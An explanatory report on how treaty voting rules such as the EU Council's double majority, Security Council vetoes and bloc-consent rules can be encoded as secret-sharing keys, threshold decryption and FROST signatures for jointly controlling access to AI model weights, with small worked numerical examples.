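Proposals that come from neither the European Commission nor the EU's High Representative for foreign affairs need 20 states instead of 15, along with the same 65% of the population. Like IMF decisions with different quotas, they would need a separately split key.

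### Why the EU rule looks hard to encode

The 24-state route almost never matters, because it changes the result only when three states that together hold more than 35% of the population refuse and all the others agree. *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (2025) cites an earlier count of 19 such groups of 24 states. With 2026 populations, there are 20, out of about 134 million possible groups. In 13 of the 20, Germany and France are two of the three states that refuse.

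Yet this provision makes the rule unusually complicated by one standard measure, its dimension. A rule's dimension is the smallest number of weighted rules that reproduce it when all of them must be satisfied. An ordinary weighted vote has dimension one. Kurz and Napel list the US federal legislative system and the procedure for amending Canada's constitution as examples of dimension two, and Hong Kong's Legislative Council and the EU Council's previous rules as examples of dimension three. They proved that the current EU rule had a dimension of at least seven, a record for a real voting body.

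Their proof extends the swapping test for weighted rules. Consider two groups that lose under the 2026 figures:

- Everyone except Germany, France, Denmark and Malta, with 64.9% of the population.
- Everyone except Italy, Spain, Poland and the Netherlands, with 63.6%.

If the first group trades Italy to the second for Denmark and Malta, both groups win. The first wins because it now has 24 states and is missing only Germany, France and Italy. The second wins with 22 states and 75.4% of the population. The trade doesn't change the two groups' combined weight, whatever weights the states are given. So any single weighted rule that accepts every winning group must also accept at least one of the original groups, and rejecting both takes at least two weighted rules.

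Kurz and Napel found seven losing groups, any two of which allow such a swap, so at least seven weighted rules are necessary. They also showed that at most 13,368 are needed. Kober and Weltge (2020) raised the minimum to eight in *Improved lower bound on the dimension of the EU council's voting rules* by also considering swaps among three losing groups.

Chen, Cheung and Ng (2019), in *An upper bound on the dimension of the voting system*, had already cut the maximum number of rules needed to 24 for the 2014 populations and to 25 for those of 2016 to 2018. The first rule on their 2014 list requires 16 of the 28 states that were then members. The next 22 are versions of the population rule, one for each state outside the six largest, and each version credits its state with 33 million extra inhabitants. Any group of 25 or more states that falls short of 65% contains all 22 smaller states, so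 it gets the bonus in every version and passes. A group that falls short of 65% and lacks one of the 22 fails that state's version because it gets no bonus there. The last rule blocks the one losing group that would otherwise pass.

All these bounds count the UK as a member. Chen and colleagues used 2018 populations for the 27 remaining members and put the dimension between 8 and 1,362.

Dimension counts only weighted rules joined by "and", but the treaty's wording also includes an "or". Kurz and Napel show that three weighted rules are enough when both are available, and that no formula can use fewer. They call this number the Boolean dimension. The provision that raises the dimension to at least eight therefore adds only one number to what each state stores. A dealer who could use only "and" would need many more shares. The list of 24 rules would require more than twenty times as many as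 the formula used here, and a list of 1,362 would require far more than that.

*Are weighted games sufficiently good for binary voting?* (2020) notes that some rules have no short formula, even when each part of the formula can be a whole weighted rule. Even these rules are practical for a body the size of the EU Council. Nir (2026) proved in *Resolving the Complexity of Linear Secret Sharing* that any monotone rule for *n* members has a linear scheme in which each member holds at most 2^(⌈*n*/2⌉ − 1) + 1 numbers. With 27 members, that limit is 8,193 numbers, or about 262 kilobytes, per member.

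Nir's method divides the members into a left half and a right half. For every possible group in the right half, the dealer draws a random number, called a pad, and gives it to the right-half members outside that group. For every possible group in the left half, the dealer takes the key, adds the pads of all the right-half groups that would lose in combination with it, and splits the result among the left-half group's members. (If a group has no left-half members, its right-half members hold the corresponding masked key directly.)

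When a winning group meets, its left-half members reassemble their masked key, and its right-half members hold between them every pad needed to unmask it. If none of them held a given pad, they would all belong to a right-half group that loses with those same left-half members, which is impossible because a winning group cannot be part of a losing one. A losing group always lacks the pad for its own right-half members, and that pad hides the key in every version the group can reassemble.

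The bound doubles with every two extra members. For 193 states, it exceeds 10²⁸ numbers per state. Nir notes that almost all rules for large groups need shares roughly as large as the bound under any linear scheme.

### Counting states and contributions

The Global Environment Facility (GEF), which pays for environmental projects mainly in developing countries, requires a majority of both countries and contributions when its council holds a formal vote. Under GEF's *Amendments to Instrument for the Establishment of a Restructured Global Environment Facility* (2023), the council normally decides by consensus. If it cannot reach consensus on a matter of substance, any council member may demand a formal vote. To pass, a proposal then needs support representing 60% of all participating countries and 60% of total contributions.

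To enforce this rule, the dealer only has to split the key into two parts that are both needed to use it. The dealer distributes shares of the first part equally among the countries, and shares of the second in proportion to what they have paid. If there were 180 countries, any 108 could recover the first part. A country that had paid nothing would receive one share of the first part and none of the second.

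Countries that have paid more than 40% of the money can therefore block a decision, however few they are, and so can more than 40% of the countries, even if they have paid nothing. In a joint AI laboratory where three or four states paid for most of the computing, unlocking a model under this rule would require both the main funders and broad support among the members. Under a single weighted vote like the IMF's, the funders might need few other countries' votes.

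The GEF's council has only 32 seats, many of which represent groups of countries. The dealer should still issue shares by country, because a council member who represents several countries may cast each country's votes separately. Contributions are counted cumulatively, so a donor that stops paying keeps the votes it has bought, though its percentage falls as others continue to pay. As with the IMF's votes, the dealer would have to reissue the contribution shares as the total grew.

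Under Intelsat's permanent agreement, each governor on the board represented one or more members and had votes based on those members' use of the satellites. According to JAXA's *Article IX*, the Japanese space agency's copy of the provision, a substantive decision needed either at least four governors who together held two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, however many votes they held. This rule has the same form as the EU rule, so the same three-part key would encode it. On a board of 20, the second route would take 17 governors. A US governor with 40% of the votes could keep the others below two-thirds, but the other 19 could still pass the decision by the second route. To block it, the US would have needed three more governors on its side.

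## How can keys give a state a veto or require each bloc's consent?

While a double majority counts the same votes in two ways, other treaties sort members into groups and require support from each group. *How to (Really) Share a Secret* (Simmons, 1990) gives the example of a treaty that puts an action under the joint control of a Russian team and an American team. Two members of each team must agree to the action, and extra Russians cannot make up for a missing American. The same rule would suit two rival powers that jointly owned an AI model.

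Suppose each team has three people. A quota of four out of six would let three Russians act with a single American. The dealer instead splits the key into a Russian part and an American part and shares each part within its team. If the key is 5, modulo 11 as before, the parts could be 3 and 2. The dealer shares the 3 along the line 3 + 4x, which gives the Russians 7, 0 and 4. The dealer shares the 2 along the line 2 + 6x, which gives the Americans 8, 3 and 9. Any two Russians can recover the 3, but even all three together can't narrow down the key, because the American part could be any number from 0 to 10.

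Simmons called this a compartmented scheme. The number of people needed can differ between compartments, and the rule can require only some of the compartments. With three national teams, for example, the dealer could split the key so that any two national parts recover it.

### Why no weights fit the treaty rule

The swapping test from the earlier sections shows that weighted votes cannot express Simmons's rule. Call the Russians R1, R2 and R3 and the Americans A1, A2 and A3, and take two groups that can both act:

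- R1, R2, A1 and A2
- R2, R3, A2 and A3

If the first group trades R1 for the second group's A3, neither group can act. The first becomes R2, A1, A2 and A3, with only one Russian, and the second becomes R1, R2, R3 and A2, with only one American.

The swap doesn't change the two groups' combined weight, so no choice of weights can make both original groups meet a quota and both new groups fall short of it.

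Gvozdeva and colleagues cite a theorem by Alan Taylor and William Zwicker showing that this test detects every rule that cannot be expressed with weights. For any such rule, some collection of winning groups can trade members until all of them lose, although the trade may involve more than two groups. No such trade exists when each team has only two people, for instance, because all four must then agree. Giving each person one share and setting the quota at four implements that rule.

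### Ranks instead of teams

Simmons also considered organisations whose members have ranks. Suppose any two vice-presidents of a bank, or any three senior tellers, can open the vault. A dealer could split the key twice, once among the vice-presidents and once among the tellers, but then one vice-president and two tellers could not open the vault. Simmons thought a bank would find that unacceptable, and required that a senior member always be able to stand in for a junior one. He called such schemes multilevel, and later writers call the rules hierarchical.

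Weights can express this example. If each vice-president holds three shares, each teller holds two, and the quota is six, the vault opens for two vice-presidents, three tellers, or one vice-president and two tellers. Simmons objected that this method makes the most senior people look after the most secret material. He wanted each person to hold a single number, with its contribution depending on how it fitted with the others.

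A small scheme by Slinko and colleagues has two senior and three junior members. The dealer draws a line, as in Shamir's scheme, and adds a random multiple of x² to get a parabola. Both equal the key at x = 0. Each senior gets a value of the line, and each junior gets a value of the parabola. For example, with the line 5 + 3x and the parabola 5 + 3x + 2x², calculated modulo 11, seniors 1 and 2 get 8 and 0, and juniors 1, 2 and 3 get 10, 8 and 10.

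Two seniors can find the line, and three juniors can find the parabola. If senior 1 meets juniors 1 and 2, they compare senior 1's share with junior 1's, both at x = 1. The parabola is 2 above the line there, so the multiple of x² is 2. At x = 2 the parabola must then be 8 above the line, so they subtract 8 from junior 2's share to get the line's value, 0. The group has two points on the line and can recover the key.

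The dealer has to choose the numbers carefully, or a group entitled to the key may be unable to recover it. Slinko and colleagues do their arithmetic modulo 5, where senior 2 and juniors 1 and 3 are entitled to the key under the rule but cannot recover it, because the group's three equations happen not to be independent. Modulo 11, every entitled group can recover the key.

A hierarchical rule of this kind makes it easier for senior members to act but gives them no veto, since enough juniors can act without them. *Hierarchical Threshold Secret Sharing* (Tassa, 2007) instead deals with rules that require both seniority and numbers, such as a bank transfer that needs three employees, at least one of them a department manager. In general, Tassa's rule sets a minimum number of members from the top rank, a higher minimum from the top two ranks together, and so on, and a group must meet every minimum.

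To require three employees, including at least one manager, the dealer can build the key from two random parts, one that every manager holds and one that any three employees can recover together. Each manager then has to hold two secret numbers, but Tassa found a way to give every employee just one. The dealer assigns each employee a point on the horizontal axis and chooses a parabola. Each manager receives the parabola's value at their point, and each teller receives only its slope at theirs.

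The same parabola, 5 + 3x + 2x², has slope 3 + 4x. Managers 1 and 2 get the values 10 and 8, and tellers 3, 4 and 5 get the slopes 4, 8 and 1. Changing the key moves the curve up or down without altering its slope, so tellers alone learn nothing about the key, however many of them meet. But two tellers can work out the coefficients 3 and 2, and manager 1 can then subtract both from 10 to get the key, 5.

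Here too, a careless choice of numbers can shut out a group that should succeed. Suppose the managers had numbers 1 and 3 and a teller had number 2. A parabola's slope at the midpoint between two points equals its average slope between them, so the managers could calculate the teller's share themselves, and it would give them no new information. Tassa proves that numbering the members in order of rank prevents this problem if the prime is large enough, and that random numbers almost always work.

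### The Security Council with one share per member

Leaving abstentions aside, the UN Security Council's rule is of Tassa's type because it requires all five permanent members and at least nine members overall. It can also be expressed with the weights given earlier, 7 for each permanent member and 1 for each elected member, with a quota of 39. A weight of 7 is just large enough to give each permanent member a veto, since the other four and all ten elected members together have only 38. All five permanent members with only three elected members also have 38, one short of the quota.

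The weighted version takes 45 shares, but a version with mandatory shares, which no group can do without, takes only 15. The dealer gives each permanent member a random number and chooses a sixth number so that all six add up to the key. The dealer then shares the sixth number among the elected members so that any four can recover it. For example, if the permanent members' numbers are 2, 9, 4, 7 and 1, they add up to 23, which is 1 modulo 11, so the sixth must be 4 to make a key of 5. Without France's number, the other 14 members learn nothing about the key, even if they combine all their shares.

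The two versions give the same groups access but differ in what happens when shares leak. Under the weighted version, the other 14 members together are only one share short of the quota. If a thief gave them a copy of any one of France's seven shares, France could no longer veto anything they all agreed on. If France kept its shares in seven different places, it would have to guard all of them.

Mandatory shares also make it easier to change the membership. Five of the ten elected members leave the Council each year. Under the weighted version, the dealer would have to issue new shares to everyone. Under the mandatory version, the dealer can raise the sixth number by a random amount, lower one permanent member's number by the same amount, and split the new sixth number among the current elected members. If the sixth number stayed the same, any four of the five who left could still recover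 it from their old shares. The key doesn't change, and the other four permanent members keep their shares, but the permanent member whose number changed has to destroy the old number.

Weights work for the Security Council only because every permanent member has a veto. Suppose a reform let a resolution pass with any four of the five permanent members, still with nine votes in total. One winning group could be every permanent member except France, plus five elected members, and another could be every permanent member except China, plus the other five elected members. If China moves to the second group and two elected members move to the first, the first group has only three permanent members and the second has only eight votes. Both groups now lose, so no set of weights can represent the reformed rule.

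Hameed and Slinko (2012), in *Roughly Weighted Hierarchical Simple Games*, list all the cases in which a rule of Tassa's type has weights. With two ranks that both matter, there are three: the rule requires the whole top rank, as the Council's does; the overall minimum is one higher than the top rank's minimum; or the lower rank has one more member than the difference between the two minimums. The reformed Council would fit none of these, since it would require four permanent members and nine members overall, and its lower rank has ten members. The dealer could still encode its rule with two random parts, one that any four permanent members can recover and one that any nine members can, or use Tassa's slopes and give each member one number.

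### Treaties that require consent by bloc

International lawyers use the term "concurrent majority" for a rule that requires a majority in each of several blocs. The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a Multilateral Fund that pays developing countries' costs of complying. Its Executive Committee has seven members from the developing countries that qualify for the fund's support and seven from the other parties, according to the rules of procedure (UN Environment Programme, *Annex VI*). In November 2025, the parties endorsed members including Brazil, India and Mexico from the first group and the United States, Japan and France from the second (ECOLEX, 2025).

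The committee decides by consensus if it can. Otherwise a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, including a majority of each group. UNEP's *Article 10* applies the same test when all the Protocol's parties make decisions about the fund. If all 14 committee members vote, a decision needs ten votes, with at least four from each group. Any five members, or any four from the same group, can therefore block a decision.

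Weighted votes can't reproduce this rule either. One winning group might have four developing countries and six others, and a second might have six developing countries and four others. If the first group trades a developing country for one of the second group's other countries, the first has three developing countries and seven others, and the second has seven developing countries and three others. Both groups still have ten votes, but neither wins because each lacks a majority on one side.

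The dealer can split the key into three parts. Any ten members can recover the first, any four developing countries the second, and any four of the others the third. Each member then holds two numbers. Tassa and Dyn (2008), in *Multipartite Secret Sharing by Bivariate Interpolation*, show how to give each member only one. They first restate the rule: a decision needs ten votes, counting no more than six from either side, so seven votes from one side and three from the other count as only nine.

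The dealer draws a separate polynomial with six random coefficients for each side and gives each member one value of their side's polynomial. Six members from one side can work out their whole polynomial, so a seventh adds nothing. The key depends on all 12 coefficients of the two polynomials. The dealer publishes two equations that link the coefficients, so the members must supply ten more equations to recover the key. Six members from one side and four from the other can do this, as can five from each side, but seven and three are one equation short.

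A minimum for each bloc and a cap on each bloc are equivalent only when there are two blocs. Tassa and Dyn point out that with three or more, drafters have to choose between them. A minimum stops the majority from leaving out a weak bloc, while a cap stops a strong bloc from dominating.

Small differences in a treaty's wording can change the key. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, has a 36-member council. Its *Consolidation of Part XI* (2025) divides most of the council's members into four voting chambers. Three have four members each, drawn respectively from the largest consumers or importers of the minerals concerned, the largest investors in seabed mining, and the major exporters. The fourth contains the council's other developing countries. A state that qualifies for several groups may represent only one, so no member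 votes in two chambers.

If the council cannot reach consensus, most decisions of substance pass with a two-thirds majority, provided they are "not opposed by a majority in any one of the chambers". To reject a mining plan that the Authority's Legal and Technical Commission has recommended, however, the council needs a two-thirds majority that includes "a majority of members present and voting in each of the chambers".

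A two-two split in a chamber of four is not a majority for or against a decision. An ordinary decision can pass with two votes in that chamber because only a majority against it would block it, but rejecting a mining plan takes three votes because it requires a majority for rejection. Two members of such a chamber can save a plan that the other 34 council members want to reject.

If every member votes yes or no, the key for ordinary decisions has five parts. Any 24 members can recover the first, any two members of each small chamber can recover that chamber's part, and any half of the developing countries' chamber can recover the last. For the rejection of a plan, the dealer would raise two to three and a half to a majority. (Once members may abstain, a chamber can fail to oppose a decision without giving it any votes, and this key no longer matches the treaty.)

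Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal survey, describes the Authority as needing all four blocs to vote in favour. A dealer who followed that summary for ordinary decisions would require three of the four states in each small chamber, so any two states in one of those chambers could block decisions that the treaty allows to pass.

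### The price of a mandatory share

In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the professional body for cryptographers, lost the result of its own election because decrypting the votes required all three shares of a key. Three trustees each held one share. According to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, all three were required so that no two trustees could collude to read individual votes or determine the outcome. One trustee, Moti Yung, lost his share. In a statement reproduced in the Cryptography mailing list's *When your security is too secure*, the IACR attributed the loss to an honest mistake and said that nobody could obtain the result.

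According to heise online's *WTF*, the association had to repeat about a month of voting for seven posts. It changed the rule so that any two of the three trustees could decrypt the votes. That protects the next election against one lost key, but it also lets two trustees collude, which the original rule was meant to prevent.

If five states each held a mandatory share of the only key to a model's weights and one state lost its share, the members would have to train the model again, which is much harder than holding an election again. Under a simple quota, the other four could still recover the key and even calculate the missing share. A mandatory share gives its holder a veto because nobody else can calculate it.

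The other members also cannot tell whether a mandatory share is missing because the state objects, its government has collapsed or someone has threatened the official in charge. A legal veto applies to one vote, and a later government can take a different view. But a state that destroys its share blocks every future use of the key, and it can say that the loss was an accident.

Mandatory shares suit a locked model better than chip licences that expire. A thief would need all five shares to steal the model, but an attacker could stop the chips by keeping just one state from using its share.

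### Letting a bloc act as one holder

A state can keep its veto and reduce the risk of losing its mandatory share by splitting that share among its own officials. Simmons describes treaty controls of this kind in *Prepositioned Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes*. Each nation makes a single input, and no nation can substitute for another. Each also chooses its own internal rule for making that input, such as requiring two officers to act together or using a hierarchical rule.

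Suppose each of five states has a 1% chance of losing its mandatory share in a given year, and the losses are independent. The chance of losing at least one share, and therefore the key, is then 4.9%. If each state instead splits its share among three offices so that any two can recover it, and each office has the same 1% chance of losing its piece, the risk falls to about 0.15%. Theft also becomes harder, because a thief must steal pieces from two offices in each state.

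Simmons also worried about what military planners call decapitation, an attack that destroys a headquarters before it can pass on the codes its subordinates need. In Simmons's example, a commander gives each of a missile battery's twelve officers a piece of secret information in peacetime, but even all twelve pieces together reveal nothing. If war looks likely, the commander sends one more number, and any two officers can then launch. A government could protect its mandatory share in the same way. It could add a random number to the share, split the sum among twelve officials so that any two could recover the sum, and release the random number only in a crisis. This helps only if the government sees the crisis coming, because the officials could not recover the share if an attack destroyed the random number before its release.

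Several states can also hold one mandatory share as a bloc. The EU, for example, could split its share among its members so that only a group meeting the Council's double-majority rule could use it. No single member could then paralyse the treaty by losing its piece. When a new state joined the bloc, the bloc could redivide its share without involving the other holders, as long as its members destroyed their old pieces.

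However, outvoted members of a bloc lose all influence over the decision. If the two sides of the Multilateral Fund's committee each acted as one holder by simple majority, four of the seven members on each side would be enough to use the key. That would take eight votes out of 14 instead of ten, and the six who disagreed could not combine across the two sides to block the decision. The treaty's other members must also trust any bloc that splits its own share, since one powerful state inside the bloc could keep a copy of the whole share and they could not detect it.

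Drafters can limit both problems by requiring an overall threshold as well as each bloc's consent, as the Montreal Protocol does. In the three-part key, one part takes ten of the 14 states to recover, and a common dealer gives each state its own share of that part. A state that secretly controlled its bloc's share would still need nine others to use the key, and any five states could block its use by refusing.

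## Should members rebuild the key or sign without rebuilding it?

If states pool their shares to unlock a jointly owned model, anyone who sees the rebuilt key can use it again, for any purpose, without another vote. Shamir's cheque-signing machine carries the same risk. If it kept its copy of the company's key instead of destroying it, it could sign every later cheque without any executive's card.

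Any two of the three members, who hold the shares 8, 0 and 3, can recover the key, 5. If members 1 and 3 rebuild it so that a laboratory can test a model for a week, each of them can afterwards use the key alone, and so can the laboratory's administrator or a spy who copied the machine's memory. New shares of the same key would not help, because these people no longer need shares. The members would have to choose a new key, encrypt their models again and hope that nobody had kept the old encrypted files. If the key produced signatures, they would have to replace the matching public key in every device that checks the signatures.

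Brandão and Peralta (2026), in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, describe any party with access to a whole key as a point of failure for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Writing for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), they ask cryptographers for designs in which members jointly compute the key's output, such as a signature or a decrypted message, without ever bringing the key together in one place.

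### Decrypting in parts

A model's weights are too large for joint decryption, so a computer encrypts them with an ordinary fast cipher under a random 32-byte file key. It then encrypts the file key under the members' joint public key and stores the result beside the weights. The members only have to decrypt the file key together, however large the model is.

A small example of one common method, ElGamal encryption, uses powers of 2 modulo 23. Since 2¹¹ is 2,048, which is 1 modulo 23, the exponents wrap around at 11, as the shares do. The members' private key is still 5, and their public key is 2⁵ = 32, or 9 modulo 23. With numbers of realistic size, no ordinary computer could work out the private key from the public one.

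Suppose the file key is 10. The computer draws a random exponent, say 4, and calculates 2⁴ = 16 and 9⁴, which is 6 modulo 23. It multiplies the file key by 6 to get 60, or 14 modulo 23. Then it stores 16 and 14 and erases the 4 and the 6. Anyone with the private key, 5, could find the 6 again by raising 16 to the fifth power modulo 23.

Members 1 and 3 can find it without knowing the private key, because recovery is linear. For this pair, the key is always 7 times member 1's share plus 5 times member 3's. Here that is 56 + 15 = 71, or 5 modulo 11. They proceed as follows:

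1. Member 1 raises 16 to the power of its share, 8, and publishes the result, 12.
2. Member 3 raises 16 to the power of its share, 3, and publishes the result, 2.
3. Anyone can now multiply 12⁷ by 2⁵, which gives 6. Multiplying powers adds their exponents, so this is the same as raising 16 to the fifth power.
4. Dividing 14 by 6 modulo 23 gives the file key, 10.

The published numbers don't reveal the shares, for the same reason that the public key doesn't reveal the private one. They also don't unlock any other model, because the computer draws a new random exponent for each file key.

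In this simple form, a thief could disguise one model's locked file key as another's and ask the members to decrypt it. Practical schemes therefore include one proof that lets members reject an altered request and a second that exposes a false partial result from a member.

Threshold decryption still produces the whole file key, and whoever receives it can decrypt that model for as long as they keep a copy of the encrypted weights. The method limits an approval to one file but cannot make it expire. The members could send their encrypted partial results to a sealed processor of the kind Petrie and colleagues propose, so that the file key appeared only inside it. The limit on later use would then depend on the processor, not on the key shares.

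### Signing in parts with FROST

A signature gives permission without revealing a secret. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024, RFC 9591) specifies a way for members to produce a signature together.

A Schnorr signature proves that the signer knows the private key, but hides the key behind a random number that the signer uses only once, called a nonce. In a simplified version, members 1 and 3 draw the nonces 8 and 9. They publish 2⁸ and 2⁹, which are 3 and 6 modulo 23, and multiply them to get 18. A public hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint, then converts the message, the 18 and the public key into a number called the challenge. Suppose it is 4. Each member adds its nonce to the challenge times its multiplier times its share:

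- Member 1 sends 8 + 4 × 7 × 8 = 232, or 1 modulo 11.
- Member 3 sends 9 + 4 × 5 × 3 = 69, or 3 modulo 11.

The signature consists of the 18 and the sum of the replies, 4. A verifier that stores only the public key, 9, recomputes the challenge and checks that 2⁴ equals 18 × 9⁴ modulo 23. Both sides are 16, so the signature is valid.

FROST adds a second nonce per member and works in two rounds. In the first, each signer draws two nonces and sends a coordinator a public value for each, called a commitment. In the second, the coordinator sends every signer the message and the list of commitments. Each signer checks that its commitments are on the list and computes a "binding factor" by hashing the message and the list together. It multiplies its second nonce by this factor, adds the first nonce, and uses the total as its nonce in the reply. The binding factor ties the reply to one message and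 one group of signers. Without it, a dishonest signer could combine replies from several signing sessions into a forgery.

The coordinator adds up the replies. The verifier receives the message and one signature, which it checks exactly as if a single person had signed. In one version the signature is 64 bytes long, and software for Ed25519, a widely used type of signature, can check it. A chip would need one public key and no information about the treaty's voting rule. However, the signature would not show which members had signed.

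The coordinator holds no secrets and cannot forge a signature, but it can refuse to run the protocol. Members can replace it by sending messages directly to one another. A signer that sends a wrong number spoils the signature, but the others can identify that signer by checking each reply against its sender's public value. They can then start again without that signer if enough others remain.

Reusing a nonce is far more dangerous because it can reveal a member's share. If member 1 used the nonce 8 again with a challenge of 6, its reply would be 8 + 6 × 7 × 8 = 344, or 3 modulo 11. The challenge and the reply would both be 2 higher than before, so 7 times the share must be 1 modulo 11, which is true only if the share is 8. Connolly and colleagues therefore require signers to delete each nonce after use.

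The members also need a way to create the key without anyone learning it. A dealer who computes the shares knows the key and could keep it. Instead, each member can draw its own random line and give every member one value from it. Each member adds up the values it has received, and the totals lie on a new line whose starting value nobody knows. The members must commit to their lines before seeing anyone else's values, or the last member to choose could influence the key.

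Signing without rebuilding the key doesn't prevent members who can authorise an action from pooling their shares anyway. If members 1 and 3 agree today, they can secretly rebuild the key, and member 1 can use it alone next year after member 3 has changed its mind. To rule this out, each member would have to keep its share in a device that computes partial results from the share but never releases it, and the other members would have to trust that device.

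### Weighted votes and standards

FROST as specified gives every signer one equal share, but its arithmetic also works for the linear schemes in earlier sections. A state with several shares could multiply each share by its own factor, add the results and send a single reply, though this version would need its own security proof. According to *Verifiable Weighted Secret Sharing* (2025), the more usual method is to treat each vote as a separate signer.

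Several recent designs avoid that overhead. *Enhancing Blockchain Proof of Stake with Active Weighted Signatures* (Choi, Jang and colleagues, 2026) adapts FROST by encoding extra weight in the polynomial's derivatives, which generalise the slopes in Tassa's scheme. In its tests, a member with 49 times the weight needed only 3.29 times the computation. Changing weights or the quota took 4.1% to 22.3% of the time needed to set up a new key.

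*Weighted Cryptography with Weight-Independent Complexity* (Goel, Sasmal and Wang, 2026) went further by making the cost of both decryption and Schnorr signatures independent of the size of the weights. Its method also handles any monotone rule that a small circuit of "and" and "or" steps can express. However, the method needs a trusted setup, and its security guarantee for decryption and signing assumes that members follow the protocol, which rival states could not safely expect of one another.

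The scheme in *Silent Threshold Cryptography from Pairings* (Waters and Wu, 2025) needs no dealer or joint setup. Each member chooses its own key pair, and anyone can compute the group's public key from the members' public keys. The scheme supports both simple quotas and formulas built from "and" and "or", so it could require each bloc's consent.

Other designs have the verifier check whether the quota is met. In *Differential Trust* (2026), whoever combines the members' signatures adds a short proof of the signers' total weight, and the verifier compares that weight with a threshold. Garg, Jain and colleagues had already shown in *hinTS* that a scheme of this general kind could support weights without extra overhead and let users choose the threshold after setup.

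Neither these designs nor FROST is a standard. Connolly and colleagues published FROST as an informational document. NIST's notes on threshold Schnorr signatures have remained a draft since August 2022, according to its list of publications. The call by Brandão and Peralta is meant to build a public collection of designs, code and test results that could inform later recommendations.

NIST reports that teams submitted 60 preview write-ups in 2026, in three rounds of 26, 10 and 24. The write-ups include FROST and several schemes for threshold decryption. The original timetable set a deadline of 19 October 2026 for complete submissions, but in November NIST had not yet confirmed a date.

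Quantum computers are also a risk to a treaty meant to last for decades. A large one could calculate a FROST or ElGamal private key from the public key, and NIST plans to disallow its vulnerable signature and encryption standards by 2035. Locked models are at risk sooner, because a thief could copy the encrypted files now and decrypt them later. *Efficient Threshold ML-DSA* (2026) presents the first threshold signature scheme fully compatible with ML-DSA, one of NIST's quantum-resistant standards.

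### Tying an approval to one action

A rebuilt key is just a number, so members cannot attach conditions to it. A signature, by contrast, is valid only for the exact message that the members signed. That message could contain:

- the hash of one model file
- the data centre that may run it
- the permitted operation, such as testing or further training
- the start and end dates
- a serial number, so that nobody can use the approval twice.

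Changing a single digit of the weights would change the file's hash, so the approval would no longer match. An approval to test one version of a model therefore cannot authorise the release of another.

*Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system like this built for robot software. A publisher signs the hash of a software package, and each robot's controller checks the signature against a local list of trusted public keys. In strict mode, the controller rejected every package that came from an unknown publisher, had a forged signature, had changed since signing or came from a publisher whose key the operator had removed, across 1,000 trials of each kind of attack.

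Outdated packages with genuine signatures were harder to stop, and the controller rejected 96.6% of those that attackers offered. The other 34 got through because of how the software compared version numbers, not because of any flaw in the signatures. A chip that checks treaty approvals would face the same problem, since an expired approval still carries a valid signature. To reject it, the chip needs a clock that its owner cannot turn back, or a reliable record of which serial numbers it has already accepted.

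Limits on a model's purpose are even harder to enforce. A chip can calculate a file's hash, but it cannot detect whether a laboratory is using a model for medical research or weapons design. The members would have to translate the permitted purpose into something the chip can check, such as the hashes of the programs allowed to run. Each government must also confirm that the message it signs describes what it intends to approve, because a signature on a misleading message is still valid.

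### Leaving the rule to the verifier

Members can also skip the joint key. In a multisignature, each state signs the message with its own ordinary key, and the verifier checks the signatures against a written rule. For the EU Council's double majority, the verifier would store 27 public keys, the population figures and the formula. It would count the valid signatures, add up the signers' populations and accept the message if they satisfied either route to a majority. With Ed25519, 27 signatures take up only 1,728 bytes.

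The verifier can use exact populations. When the figures change, someone updates a table, and no state needs new shares. A winning coalition also has no joint key to rebuild. A state can give its signing key to an ally, but the ally gains only that state's vote.

Signing requires greater trust in the verifier. In the system by Qin and colleagues, two robots with different lists of trusted keys can reach opposite decisions about the same package. By default, the system only warns about packages with no signature or an untrusted signer and installs them anyway. The operator controls the list and the setting, and so decides which signatures to trust and whether to block packages without a trusted one. On a chip that checks treaty approvals, that power would belong to whoever could update its software, perhaps the manufacturer or the state where the chip is located.

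Threshold signatures and multisignatures both need a verifier that actually checks the signature, since a chip that skips the check will accept anything. A multisignature also needs the verifier to store the right keys, weights and formula.

Suppose releasing a model takes 85% of the votes, but changing the table of votes takes only half. A coalition with 51% could give itself 85% and then release the model. Changing the voting rule must therefore be at least as hard as any action it protects. The device could start with the treaty's original rule and accept a new one only if the members had signed it under the treaty's amendment procedure. The same condition should apply to updates of the device's software, because new software could ignore the rule.

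Changing weights can be dangerous with split keys as well. Jo (2026), in *Sequence-Level Security for Active Weighted Signature Reconfiguration*, showed that a series of individually valid changes can give a coalition enough shares to sign when it previously had too few. This could happen, for example, if a member keeps an old share. Suppose the quota is six, A holds three shares and B holds two. If the members lower A's weight by one and raise B's by one, the pair should still have five votes. But if A secretly keeps its third share and the polynomial stays the same, the pair can produce six shares. Jo proposes counting old and temporary key material as well as current shares before each change, and rejecting any change that would let an unauthorised group sign.

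Multisignatures also cannot decrypt anything, so to use one with a locked model, the members need a device that holds the file key and releases it once the voting rule is satisfied. Banks and other firms use tamper-resistant devices called hardware security modules (HSMs) to guard keys. An HSM could enforce almost any voting rule, but a state that broke into it would get the whole key without a vote.

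### Combining signatures with a split secret

*Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (Porechna, 2026), published in July, describes a design that adds a split secret to ordinary signatures. Porechna developed it at EternaX Labs for firms that hold digital assets. The design has members sign separately because some quantum-resistant signatures are very inefficient to produce jointly, and because a member with its own key can switch to a new signature type just by registering a new public key.

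The members first create single-use slots. Each slot contains two random numbers that nobody knows, and every member holds a share of both. To approve an action, the members hash its description and the slot's index into a value *x*. Each member then multiplies its share of the slot's first random number by *x*, adds its share of the second, and signs the result with its ordinary key.

Suppose the two hidden numbers are 5 and 2. The shares of 5 are 8, 0 and 3, as before, and the shares of 2 are 8, 3 and 9. If *x* is 3, member 1 sends 8 × 3 + 8 = 32, which is 10 modulo 11, and member 3 sends 3 × 3 + 9 = 18, which is 7. The verifier combines these with the same multipliers as before and gets 7 × 10 + 5 × 7 = 105, which is 6 modulo 11. Computing directly from the hidden numbers gives the same result, since 5 × 3 + 2 = 17 is also 6 modulo 11. Porechna calls this result a seal.

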